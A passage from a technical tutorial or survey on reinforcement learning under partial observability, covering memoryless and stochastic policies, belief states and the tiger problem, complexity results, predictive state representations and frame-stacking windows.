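To prove that the loss from confusing 1a and 1b can be arbitrarily large, Singh and colleagues let the rewards be $+R$ and $-R$. An agent that sees the state then has a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Even the best deterministic memoryless policy earns $+R$ once and then $-R$ forever, so it falls short by $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which is 18 for $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. This loss is arbitrarily large only because $R$ can be, and scaling the rewards scales any loss. The loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns is more informative. That fraction is $\gamma$ for any $R$, so it is 90% here and approaches 100% as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

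The coin flip beats the best deterministic policy by at least 8, and this gap also grows with $R$. In an MDP, randomizing never beats the best deterministic policy, because each state has an action at least as good as any mixture. An agent that always chooses the same action at X takes it in both hidden states. After the first step, this agent is always wrong, while the coin flip is wrong only half the time. Kaelbling (1996) describes a similar failure in navigation, where an agent looking for a printer takes an infinite number of steps on average under every deterministic memoryless policy.

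Singh and colleagues compare this to game theory, where the best strategy may be random because a player can't see the opponent's move. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, turn an extended version of scissors-paper-stone into a POMDP whose hidden state is a running record of the learner's past choices, which the opponent uses to pick its reply. Any deterministic policy eventually loses every round, while the best random one breaks even by playing two of the five moves a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each.

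### What counts as the best policy

In an MDP, a single policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues show that a POMDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. In their example, which has four hidden states and three observations, the agent has a choice of action at only one observation. Choosing action A more often there raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. No memoryless policy is best for both, so "the best memoryless policy" is undefined until we choose how to weight the observations.

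Singh and colleagues propose ranking policies by their average reward per step, $\rho$. They prove that the observations' values, weighted by how often each observation occurs, sum to $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. For $p = 0.9$ in the two-state example, $\rho$ is −0.64 and the sum is −6.4. Since the divisor is the same for every policy, the discount factor does not affect the ranking. However, the average ignores anything that happens only in the first few steps. Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, instead use the expected return from the distribution of starting observations. Singh and colleagues had rejected this measure because it gives the start too much weight in a task that never ends. Both measures have a well-defined optimum, but the two optima can differ.

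### A clock is already a memory

In the two-state example, playing A on odd steps and B on even ones earns as much as remembering the last action. This policy uses only the current observation, X, but it changes over time. In an MDP, policies that change over time can't beat the best fixed one, but here changing over time raises the long-run reward per step from 0 to 1.

Sinha and colleagues measure how much an agent can gain from a clock, using a problem whose states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent starts in state 1 and sees only whether the current number is odd or even. Action 0 is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, ..., with the gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is right in all other states. The right action earns +1 and moves the agent to the next number, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to state 1. Nothing is random, so an agent that remembers its actions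 always knows its state and can choose the right action every time, which gives a return of 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Only four deterministic memoryless policies exist. The two that play action 1 on odd numbers never leave state 1 and have a return of −10. Playing 0 on odd numbers and 1 on even ones alternates between rewards of +1 and −1, for a return of 0.526. Always playing 0 repeats the rewards +1, +1, −1, for a return of 4.022, the best of the four. Sinha and colleagues also searched a fine grid of stochastic policies and found almost no improvement, so randomness doesn't always help.

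They then gave the agent a clock that counts from 1 to $L$ and starts again, and searched all deterministic policies that use the clock reading and the current observation:

| Odd period $L$ | Best return | Even period $L$ | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.022 | 2 | 4.022 |
| 3 | 7.479 | 4 | 6.184 |
| 5 | 8.810 | 6 | 7.479 |
| 7 | 9.340 | 8 | 8.488 |
| 9 | 9.607 | 10 | 8.810 |

A period of 4 is worse than a period of 3 because an agent with a four-step clock can't reproduce a three-step pattern, though it can reproduce a two-step one. In general, a longer period is certain to be at least as good only if it is a multiple of the shorter one.

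The odd periods do so well because the observation adds information that their clocks lack. Until the agent makes a mistake, its state number equals the step number, so the observation shows whether the step is odd or even. Combined with a nine-step clock, this distinguishes 18 steps. The agent can take 17 right actions and then a deliberate wrong one, which returns it to state 1 just as the 18-step cycle restarts. This gives exactly the 9.607 in the table. An eight-step clock already distinguishes odd from even steps, so the observation adds nothing to it as long as the agent makes no mistakes. Longer odd periods bring the return as close to 10 as desired, but no period reaches it, because the right sequence of actions never repeats.

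A longer period has other drawbacks. Q-learning needs a separate table for each clock reading and updates each table only once every $L$ steps. A good behaviour policy also becomes harder to find.

A clock is a memory by the definition of an agent state, since the agent updates it at each step and acts on it. Singh and colleagues exclude time-varying policies from their memoryless class for this reason. Sinha and colleagues disagree and call a clock and memory fundamentally different. In their example, an agent sees at the start which of two goals holds the reward, walks down a corridor of $2n$ identical cells and must then turn up or down. An agent that remembers only recent observations and actions needs a window longer than $2n$ steps, but a clock that repeats every three steps is enough for a corridor of any length. The agent sets off at once if the reward is at the first goal and waits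 one step if it is at the second. In the corridor it moves on two of the three clock readings and rests on the other. The reading when it reaches the junction therefore depends on the goal, and the agent uses it to choose the correct turn.

The information about the goal is in the agent's position relative to the clock, while the clock itself records nothing the agent has seen, so the environment serves as part of the memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling use the environment this way deliberately, giving a memoryless agent a bit that it can set, clear and read as part of its observation. One of their tasks is to drive a cart back and forth between a loading and an unloading point without being able to see whether it is loaded. The agent needs only one bit, which it sets at the unloading point, clears at the loading point, and uses to choose its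 direction of travel.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

A memoryless policy is easy to evaluate if the model of the environment is known. With the policy fixed, the hidden states form a Markov chain, and solving a system of linear equations gives the return. Finding a good policy is much harder. Littman proved in 1994 that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy reaches a given target is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) credits the NP-completeness result to Littman and to earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. An agent that must also learn the model has an even harder task.

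Vlassis and colleagues prove that optimising stochastic policies is also NP-hard, even for a "blind" agent that sees nothing and draws every action from the same distribution. Their proof starts from a network in which each node has three neighbours. At each step, the agent chooses a node, incurs a penalty if it is already on that node or a neighbour of it, and then moves there. The penalty is lowest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over the largest possible set of nodes that contains no two neighbours. Finding the lowest possible penalty therefore gives the size of that set, which is well known to be NP-hard to compute.

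Finding the best deterministic policy for a blind agent is trivial, since it only requires trying each action in turn. Allowing random policies can improve the best achievable performance, but it also makes the best policy harder to find.

### Improving a policy in small steps

These results rule out a fast method that always finds the best memoryless policy, but not one that keeps improving the policy it has. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, give such a method for the average reward. It estimates the value of each action at each observation from the rewards that actually follow, with no bootstrapping. Here $Q_\pi(o,a)$ is the expected total by which later rewards exceed the policy's average, and $V_\pi(o)$ is the mean of $Q_\pi(o,a)$ over the policy's own actions. Suppose the agent mixes a small share $\epsilon$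 of another policy $\pi'$ into its current policy $\pi$. The average reward then changes by

$$\Delta\rho = \epsilon \sum_o P_\pi(o) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid o)\bigl[Q_\pi(o,a) - V_\pi(o)\bigr] + O(\epsilon^2)$$

where $P_\pi(o)$ is how often the agent sees $o$ under its current policy. If some action at some observation is better than the policy's own average there, a small enough shift towards it raises the reward. The shift has to be small because changing the policy also changes how often each hidden state occurs, and this effect is confined to the $\epsilon^2$ term.

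In the two-state example with $p = 0.9$, $Q_\pi$ is 3.2 higher for B than for A. Lowering $p$ by 0.01 raises the average reward by about 0.032, from −0.640 to −0.608. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent responds to the same advantage by switching immediately to B most of the time, which is just as bad. An agent that takes small steps slows down as it approaches $p = 0.5$, where the two actions are equally good, and stops there.

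Jaakkola and colleagues show that the method converges to a local maximum if the agent finishes evaluating each policy before changing it. They also propose a faster version that evaluates and changes the policy at the same time, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. Williams and Singh tested a variant of the faster version on the two-state problem. The policy initially chose A 10% of the time and approached the 50% coin flip.

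Policy-gradient methods take similar small steps, but they adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ directly. For tasks that come in episodes, Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018), in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, write the gradient of the expected return $J$ as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid O_t)\Bigr]$$

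where $G$ is the return of the whole episode. The formula follows from the probability of an episode, which is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. Nothing in this argument requires the observations to be Markov. It works equally well if the policy acts on a longer summary of the history, such as the state of a recurrent network.

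The average over sampled episodes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient, but it is noisy because $G$ sums every reward in the episode, including many that have little to do with any given action. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues reduce the noise with value estimates that use neighbouring observations and actions as well as the current one. They prove that a version of trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy, then improves the expected return at every update. But the return is generally not a concave function of $\theta$, so an agent following the gradient may settle on a policy that is not the best one.

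A two-step problem from Pendrith and McGarity shows how this happens. The agent chooses 0 or 1, then chooses again without remembering its first choice, and the reward depends on both:

| | Second choice 0 | Second choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First choice 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy chooses 1 twice and earns a reward of 2. Choosing 0 twice earns only 1, but changing either choice alone lowers the reward, so this policy is a local optimum. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of choosing 1 at the first and second step. The expected reward is then $1 - x - 3y + 5xy$. If both probabilities start at 0.1, both partial derivatives are negative, and gradient ascent drives the probabilities to 0. If both start at 0.5, gradient ascent first raises $x$, then $y$, and reaches the best policy.

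If the agent could remember its first choice, the poor policy would no longer be stable. The agent would learn to repeat that choice, so the first step would become a decision between 1 and 2. In an MDP, a suboptimal policy is never stable in this way, because changing the action in some single state will improve it.

Discounting causes a different problem. Pendrith and McGarity prove that with undiscounted complete returns, an optimal memoryless policy is always stable, so an agent that reaches it has no reason to leave. With discounting this can fail. Suppose an agent arrives at observation D by a short route or by one that takes a step longer, each half the time, and then chooses between two actions:

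| Route to D | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.1 | 0 |
| Short | 1 | 2 |

When returns are measured from D, action 0 looks better, with an average of 1.05 against 1 for action 1. But the long route takes more steps to reach D, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward after D counts for less on that route. Discounted from the start of the episode, the average returns are 0.8955 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1. An agent that averages the returns it sees after D will therefore choose the wrong action. The policy gradient above avoids this mistake because $G$ discounts every reward from the start of the episode.

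Bootstrapping can make an optimal policy unstable even without discounting. In the two-step problem, both first choices lead to the same observation with no reward on the way, so one-step Q-learning gives them the same value and the agent comes to make them equally often. At the second step, action 0 then appears to be worth 0.5 and action 1 appears to be worth 0, so the agent abandons the policy that earns 2.

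### When the current observation is enough

The loss from using a memoryless policy depends on the problem, and is sometimes almost nothing. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested SARSA($\lambda$), which extends SARSA in the way that TD($\lambda$) extends TD(0). They set $\lambda = 0.9$, so the method still bootstraps but relies mostly on longer returns. In a maze where the agent sees only the eight squares around it, the learned policy needs 416 steps in total to reach the goal once from each of the 46 starting squares. An agent that sees its exact position needs 404, so hiding the position increases the total by only 3%. Littman had already shown by exhaustive search that no deterministic memoryless policy can do better than 416. SARSA($\lambda$) found this policy among about $10^{18}$ candidates, although it is not guaranteed to.

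In a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors, the memoryless policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials. Two earlier methods that tracked the probability of each hidden state reached it in 44.6% and 58.6%. Those methods only approximated the best use of their memory, and they did worse than a simpler policy that the agent could optimise well. The result doesn't show that memory is harmful, since an agent with memory can always ignore it.

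Williams and Singh simulated a queue in which the agent assigns each arriving job to one of three servers and sees only its type. The best deterministic policy sent each type to the server built for it and placed 87% of jobs. A learned stochastic policy placed 95% because it sometimes sent a job elsewhere, which kept queues from filling up.

Loch and Singh suggest that most well-designed engineering problems may have good policies that use little or no memory, but a handful of small test problems can't settle this. One of their own tests is evidence against it. In a grid of 11 squares, the agent can see only whether there are walls immediately to its left and right. The square next to the penalty looks the same as two others, so the best deterministic memoryless policy moves north in all three, and in one corner the agent keeps bumping into a wall until it happens to slip sideways.

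| What the agent acts on | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Current observation, best deterministic policy | 0.024 |
| Current observation, learned stochastic policy | 0.047 |
| Current and previous observation | 0.112 |
| Probabilities of the hidden states | 0.12 |

Using only the current observation, Williams and Singh's stochastic policy earned about twice the reward of the deterministic policy. Remembering one earlier observation more than doubled the reward again, bringing it close to the best result with full tracking of the hidden state. Remembering a second earlier observation brought no further gain.

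## Belief states: the exact summary and its price

In the 11-square grid, the agent that tracked the probabilities of the hidden states earned the most. Those probabilities, given everything the agent has observed and done, are its belief state:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid H_t)$$

An agent that knows the transition and observation probabilities can compute its belief state exactly, and this belief state is Markov. A learning agent usually does not know these probabilities.

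### Predict and correct

The agent doesn't have to reread its history at every step. Bayes filtering gives it a new belief from its old belief $b$, the action $a$ it has just taken and the observation $o$ that followed. The agent first predicts where the action has taken the environment:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

It then corrects the prediction by weighting each state by the probability of the observation there, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

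$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

The denominator is $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$, the probability of seeing $o$ at all. Below, $u(b,a,o)$ stands for the new belief $b'$.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can see only whether it is at the goal. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent starts in one of the other three squares, each equally likely, then moves east twice without seeing the goal:

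| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move, predicted | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| First move, corrected | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move, predicted | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Second move, corrected | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

All three observations are the same ("not the goal"), yet the agent has become fairly confident that it is in square 4. If it had started further west, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

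In the two-state example, the correction step doesn't change the belief, because both states produce X. The information comes entirely from the prediction step, which puts all the probability on 1a after an A and on 1b after a B, so remembering the last action was enough.

### The tiger problem

A simpler summary would be the most probable state. Kaelbling and colleagues reject it because the agent also needs to know how uncertain it is, as their best-known example shows.

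An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the problem starts again.

The tiger doesn't move while the agent listens, so here the prediction step changes nothing and the correction step does all the work. Let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, starting at 0.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, $p$ rises to 0.85. A second such signal raises it to

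$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

and a contrary signal after that brings it back to 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door earns $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ on average. If the agent has only one action left, it should open that door when this exceeds −1, the reward for listening, which happens when $p$ is above 0.9:

| Signals so far | Belief "tiger on left" | Average reward for opening right door | Best single action |
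|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open right door |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |

The tiger is most probably on the left in the last three rows, but the best action isn't the same in all three. An agent that stored only the most probable state could not tell these rows apart.

When more steps remain, listening also has value because it informs the agent's next action. Suppose the belief is 0.85 and two actions remain. If the agent listens, the signal has a 74.5% chance of agreeing with the belief, in which case the agent can open a door for an average reward of 6.7. Otherwise, its belief returns to 0.5 and it should listen again. The expected total is about +3.7, compared with −7.5 for opening the right-hand door immediately and then listening.

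When the problem continues indefinitely, the optimal policy is to listen until one side has had two more signals than the other. The agent then listens about 2.7 times per round, chooses the right door 97% of the time, and gains about 4 per round. If it acted on the latest signal alone, it would choose correctly at most 85% of the time and lose at least 6.5 on average whenever it opened a door, so its best policy would be never to open one.

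The less reliable the signal, the more the agent has to remember. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, the optimal policy waits for a lead of five signals. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, discuss a shortcut that would open a door too early. It takes the Q-values that would be correct if the state were visible, averages them over the belief, and picks the action with the highest average. This in effect assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one more step, so it gives no value to the information gained by listening. In the tiger problem, the shortcut opens a door once the belief passes 0.9, however good the sensor is. With the 65% sensor, that happens at a lead of four.

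### Why the belief state is Markov

An information state must predict the expected reward and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. The belief state meets both conditions, and the proof relies only on the hidden state being Markov.

Take the reward first. If the agent knew the hidden state $s$, the history would add nothing to the prediction of the reward for action $a$. It doesn't know $s$, but given the history, the probability of each $s$ is $b(s)$. The expected reward is therefore an average over the belief:

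$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t = a] = \sum_s b_t(s)\, r(s,a) = r(b_t, a)$$

The same reasoning gives the probability of the next observation:

$$\Pr(O_{t+1} = o \mid H_t, A_t = a) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s',a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b_t(s)$$

The history enters the right-hand side only through $b_t$. Once the observation arrives, the next belief is $u(b_t,a,o)$, which also depends on nothing else from the past. To find the probability of a particular next belief $b'$, we add up the probabilities of all observations that lead to it:

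$$\Pr(b_{t+1} = b' \mid H_t, A_t = a) = \sum_{o\,:\,u(b_t,a,o) = b'} \Pr(o \mid b_t, a)$$

So two histories that produce the same belief also produce the same predictions, for the next step and for every step after it.

*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lambrechts's doctoral thesis, proves the update line by line and notes an easily overlooked assumption, that the action carries no extra information about the hidden state. The assumption holds if the agent chooses its actions from its history alone, but it fails if the data come from a demonstrator who can see the tiger, because the demonstrator's choice of door reveals where the tiger is.

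The belief after a given history is the same whichever policy produced that history, because these formulas do not include the behaviour policy. In the artificial MDP to which Q-learning converges, by contrast, the behaviour policy determined the weights $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$.

### An MDP over beliefs

The beliefs can serve as the states of an MDP, the *belief MDP*. Its actions are those of the POMDP, its rewards are $r(b,a)$, and its transition probabilities are the ones just derived. Although these rewards favor an agent that believes it is in a good state, Cassandra and colleagues explain that the agent can't exploit this by deluding itself, because the update rule fixes its beliefs.

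The best achievable return from each belief satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*\bigl(u(b,a,o)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The contraction argument for MDPs applies here unchanged, because averaging over observations can't increase the largest difference between two value functions. The equation therefore has a unique bounded solution, and *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side, converges to it from any bounded starting point.

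The action that achieves the maximum depends only on $b$, so an optimal policy does not need a clock. In the odd-and-even number problem, a belief-based policy gets a return of 10, which no policy with a periodic clock quite reached.

Morad and colleagues' claim that memory restores the guarantees holds in full if the memory is the belief state and the agent can compute it. In the two-state example, the belief is the probability of being in state 1a, and it takes only three values: 0.5 at the start, 1 after action A and 0 after action B. These correspond one-to-one to the three values of the last-action memory, and their optimal values are 9, 10 and 10, respectively.

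Memory cannot raise this agent's 9 to the 10 achieved by an agent that sees the state, because this agent never received any information about where it started. The belief MDP guarantees the best result achievable from what the agent has observed, which can be much worse than the best result achievable with full visibility.

### Infinitely many beliefs

The two-state example is unusual in having only three beliefs. In the variant where staying put fails 10% of the time, let $b$ again be the probability of 1a. The update becomes

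$$b' = 1 - 0.1\,b \ \text{ after A}, \qquad b' = 0.1 - 0.1\,b \ \text{ after B}$$

An agent that starts at 0.5 and keeps playing A has the beliefs 0.95, 0.905, 0.9095 and so on. Each step adds a decimal place, whichever action the agent takes, so no belief ever occurs twice. (This assumes that the agent ignores its rewards. If it treats the reward as part of the observation, it learns which state it has just left, and four beliefs are enough after the first step: 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.)

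Lambrechts points out that with finitely many actions and observations, the agent can reach only countably many beliefs. But the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires finitely many states and infinitely many visits to each. In the tiger problem, each belief recurs if the agent keeps opening doors, but infinitely many beliefs are reachable because observations favoring one side can outnumber those favoring the other by any amount. In the variant above, both conditions fail, just as they do for full histories.

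The belief still has an advantage over the history because similar beliefs have similar values. At beliefs of 0.905 and 0.9095, the expected rewards for playing B are 0.810 and 0.819, so an estimate for one is nearly right for the other. A table can't use this similarity because it treats every entry separately. A method that shares estimates between nearby beliefs can, but the theorem for tables doesn't cover it.

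A planner can exploit more structure than closeness. In the tiger problem with one action left, the best achievable reward is the highest of three straight lines:

$$V_1(p) = \max\{\,-1,\;\; 110p - 100,\;\; 10 - 110p\,\}$$

Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that, for any finite number of remaining steps, the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. A plan for $t$ steps is a tree that specifies the first action and then a shorter plan for each possible observation. The expected return of a fixed tree is the average of its returns from the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The agent picks the best tree for its belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is piecewise linear and convex. A finite list of vectors, one for each useful tree, therefore gives the exact value of every belief.

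Because the value function is convex, the value at a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of their values. Free information therefore can't hurt an agent that acts optimally.

The drawback is that the number of trees grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, the tiger problem has 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees and about 14 million four-step trees. Algorithms can discard most of them because they are never the best choice at any belief, and only five linear pieces remain for two steps. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of their discounted solution to the tiger problem stopped changing at 56 steps. For other problems, the number of pieces grows without limit, and the infinite-horizon value function may have infinitely many. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm was faster in practice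 than earlier ones, but it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

This calculation sometimes produces a finite policy. The tiger agent doesn't have to compute probabilities, since it can choose its actions using a counter with five values, from two more signals on the right to two more on the left. But the size of the problem doesn't limit the size of the optimal controller, as the change to a 65% sensor illustrates. Kaelbling and colleagues add that some problems with only two hidden states have no finite optimal controller, because the agent has to keep an unbounded count.

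### A model that the learner lacks

Both steps of the update use the environment's probabilities, $T$ and $O$, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't know at the start. Sinha and colleagues therefore rule out belief states for learning and instead use agent states that can be updated without a model.

An agent could try to learn the model first, but errors in the model carry over to the belief. Suppose the tiger agent's model has the sensor's accuracy as 85% when it is actually 65%. After two signals from the left, the agent computes a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.78, and opening that door gives an average reward of about −15.

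The agent's belief has the wrong probabilities here, but it still determines which side leads and by how much, which is all the agent needs to know about the past. The agent could therefore still find the right policy if it learned the value of each action from experience instead of calculating it from the faulty model. This would be impossible with a worse model, such as one in which the sensor is pure noise, because the belief would stay at 0.5 whatever the agent heard and so wouldn't record the lead.

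The update also needs the correct starting distribution. An error there may have little lasting effect, because in many problems the starting distribution's influence on the belief fades as new observations arrive. This property is called filter stability.

Even with a perfect model, the belief may be too large to maintain. The prediction step sums over all current states for every possible next state. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a general update involves about a trillion pairs of states. If the state is continuous, the sums become integrals that usually have no closed form.

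The belief update is also nonlinear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that taking logarithms and dropping the rescaling makes it linear only in special cases. The tiger problem is one such case while the agent listens, because the tiger stays put and each signal raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount. When transitions are random, the logarithm of a sum keeps the update nonlinear, so a memory that can only update linearly can't in general reproduce the belief.

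### How hard optimal planning is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared the difficulty of planning with visible states and with hidden states in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). An optimal policy for an MDP takes polynomial time to compute. For a POMDP with a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is even less likely to exist than one for the NP-complete search for the best deterministic memoryless policy.

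Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory, even with unlimited time to compute beforehand.

Restricting the search to policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier. For processes with a finite number of steps, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, which is at least as hard as NP.

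Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy achieves more than a given return. Their proof builds on a known result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random between states as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. Choosing a string for the machine is like choosing a sequence of actions for an agent.

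This result holds even with discounting. It is consistent with the convergence of value iteration because value iteration produces approximations. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps changes the return by less than 0.01, so a planner can in principle get that close to the optimal value by planning 66 steps ahead. But if the optimal value equals the threshold exactly, no approximation can determine whether it is higher.

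These are all worst-case results for a planner that already has a correct model, and particular cases can be easy, as the tiger problem shows. The results still limit learning, because anyone with a model can simulate the environment and train a learner in the simulation. A learner that always found an optimal policy quickly would therefore also be a fast planner. The convergence guarantees for Q-learning are consistent with these results because they put no limit on how long learning takes.

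### Predictions in place of hidden states

The belief is a distribution over states that the agent never sees, so the agent can't check it directly against its data. *Predictive state representations*, which Lambrechts traces to work by Littman and Sutton in 2001, summarise the history with predictions about future observations. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions from now on. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if their predictions determine the prediction of every other test.

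A POMDP with $n$ hidden states never needs more than $n$ tests. For a test $q$, let $w_q(s)$ be the probability that its observations occur if the hidden state is now $s$. The prediction after history $h$ is then linear in the belief:

$$\Pr(q \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\, w_q(s)$$

Each test therefore corresponds to a vector of $n$ numbers. At most $n$ of these vectors can be linearly independent, so we can choose at most $n$ tests such that every other test's vector is a weighted sum of theirs. That test's prediction is then the same weighted sum of the chosen tests' predictions. To update the prediction for $q$ after action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent divides the prediction for "$a$, $o$, then $q$" by the prediction for "$a$, $o$".

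The tiger problem shows how this works without any mention of a tiger. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent will hear "left" if it listens now. At the start of a round, $x = 0.5$. While the agent keeps listening, the update is

$$x' = 1 - \frac{0.1275}{x} \ \text{ after "left"}, \qquad x' = \frac{0.1275}{1 - x} \ \text{ after "right"}$$

Two signals from the left take $x$ from 0.5 to 0.745 and then to 0.829, which correspond to the beliefs 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. The constant 0.1275 is the probability of hearing "left" and then "right" in two listens, which is $0.85 \times 0.15$ wherever the tiger is. An agent can estimate it by counting, without knowing that the environment has two hidden states or how reliable its sensor is.

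Predicting observations is not always enough, though. In the two-state example, the next observation is always X, so the prediction for any test of observations alone is fixed at 1 or 0, and the tests have to include rewards as well. The prediction for "play B, receive +1" is 1 after an A and 0 after a B, which is what the agent needs to know.

A learner that uses these predictions doesn't need to guess at hidden states, but it still has to find a sufficient set of tests and estimate their weights from limited data. The resulting summary is only approximately an information state, and guarantees for that case need a separate theory. The predictions also range over a continuum, as beliefs do, so a table can't hold a separate value for each.

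## Stacking frames: a fixed window of the past

A window of recent observations and actions has finitely many possible values if there are finitely many observations and actions, whereas beliefs and predictions range over a continuum. A table can therefore hold an entry for every window, and the same windows recur. The agent also needs no model. At each step it adds the latest observation and action to the window, drops the oldest, and runs an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning on the window as if it were a state.

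### Four frames of Atari

DQN, a DeepMind agent that combined Q-learning with a neural network, made this method popular. In papers from 2013 and 2015, it learned to play Atari games from the screen. It shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and, in nearly all games, chose a new action every fourth frame. The network's input was the current picture and the pictures from its three previous choices. The oldest picture was therefore 12 game frames older than the newest, or a fifth of a second at 60 frames per second. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving and roughly how fast, but the input did not include anything that had left the screen before the oldest picture.

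DQN's stack contained no actions. In many games this matters little because the frames show what the actions did. For example, a paddle appears further left after the player moves it left. In the two-state example, the observations don't show what the actions did, so Q-learning does no better with a stack of observations than with X alone. The window must also include the last action for the estimates to converge to the correct values.

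In what follows, a window of length $L$ contains the last $L$ actions and the observation that followed each:

$$W_t = (A_{t-L}, O_{t-L+1}, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_t)$$

### The window MDP

A window is an agent state that the agent updates by a fixed rule, so under a fixed behaviour policy Q-learning converges to the optimal values of an artificial MDP. For windows we can say exactly what that MDP is. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q Learning for POMDPs*, construct it from the belief update. (Their window also includes the observation just before the first action.)

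The construction starts with a fixed distribution $b^*$ over hidden states, which serves as the prior at the beginning of every window. Running the belief update through the window's actions and observations turns $b^*$ into a belief $b_W$. The expected reward for action $a$ is then an average over that belief:

$$\hat r(W,a) = \sum_s b_W(s)\, r(s,a)$$

For the transitions, suppose the agent takes action $a$ and sees $o$. The next window $W'$ is the old one without its oldest pair and with $(a,o)$ added, and its probability is that of the observation:

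$$\hat P(W' \mid W,a) = \Pr(o \mid b_W, a)$$

The real belief differs from $b_W$ only in its starting point. It starts from whatever the agent could have known $L$ steps ago, while $b_W$ always starts from $b^*$.

The variant of the two-state example in which staying put fails 10% of the time shows the effect. Let the prior be an even chance of 1a and 1b. After a single A, the belief in 1a is 0.95, so switching to B earns 0.9 on average. The same holds after a B, with the states swapped. An agent that keeps alternating therefore earns 0.9 per step in the window MDP, for a value of 9. With longer windows, an alternating agent fares as follows:

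| Actions in window | Belief in the more likely state | Reward for switching | Value of alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 9.99 |

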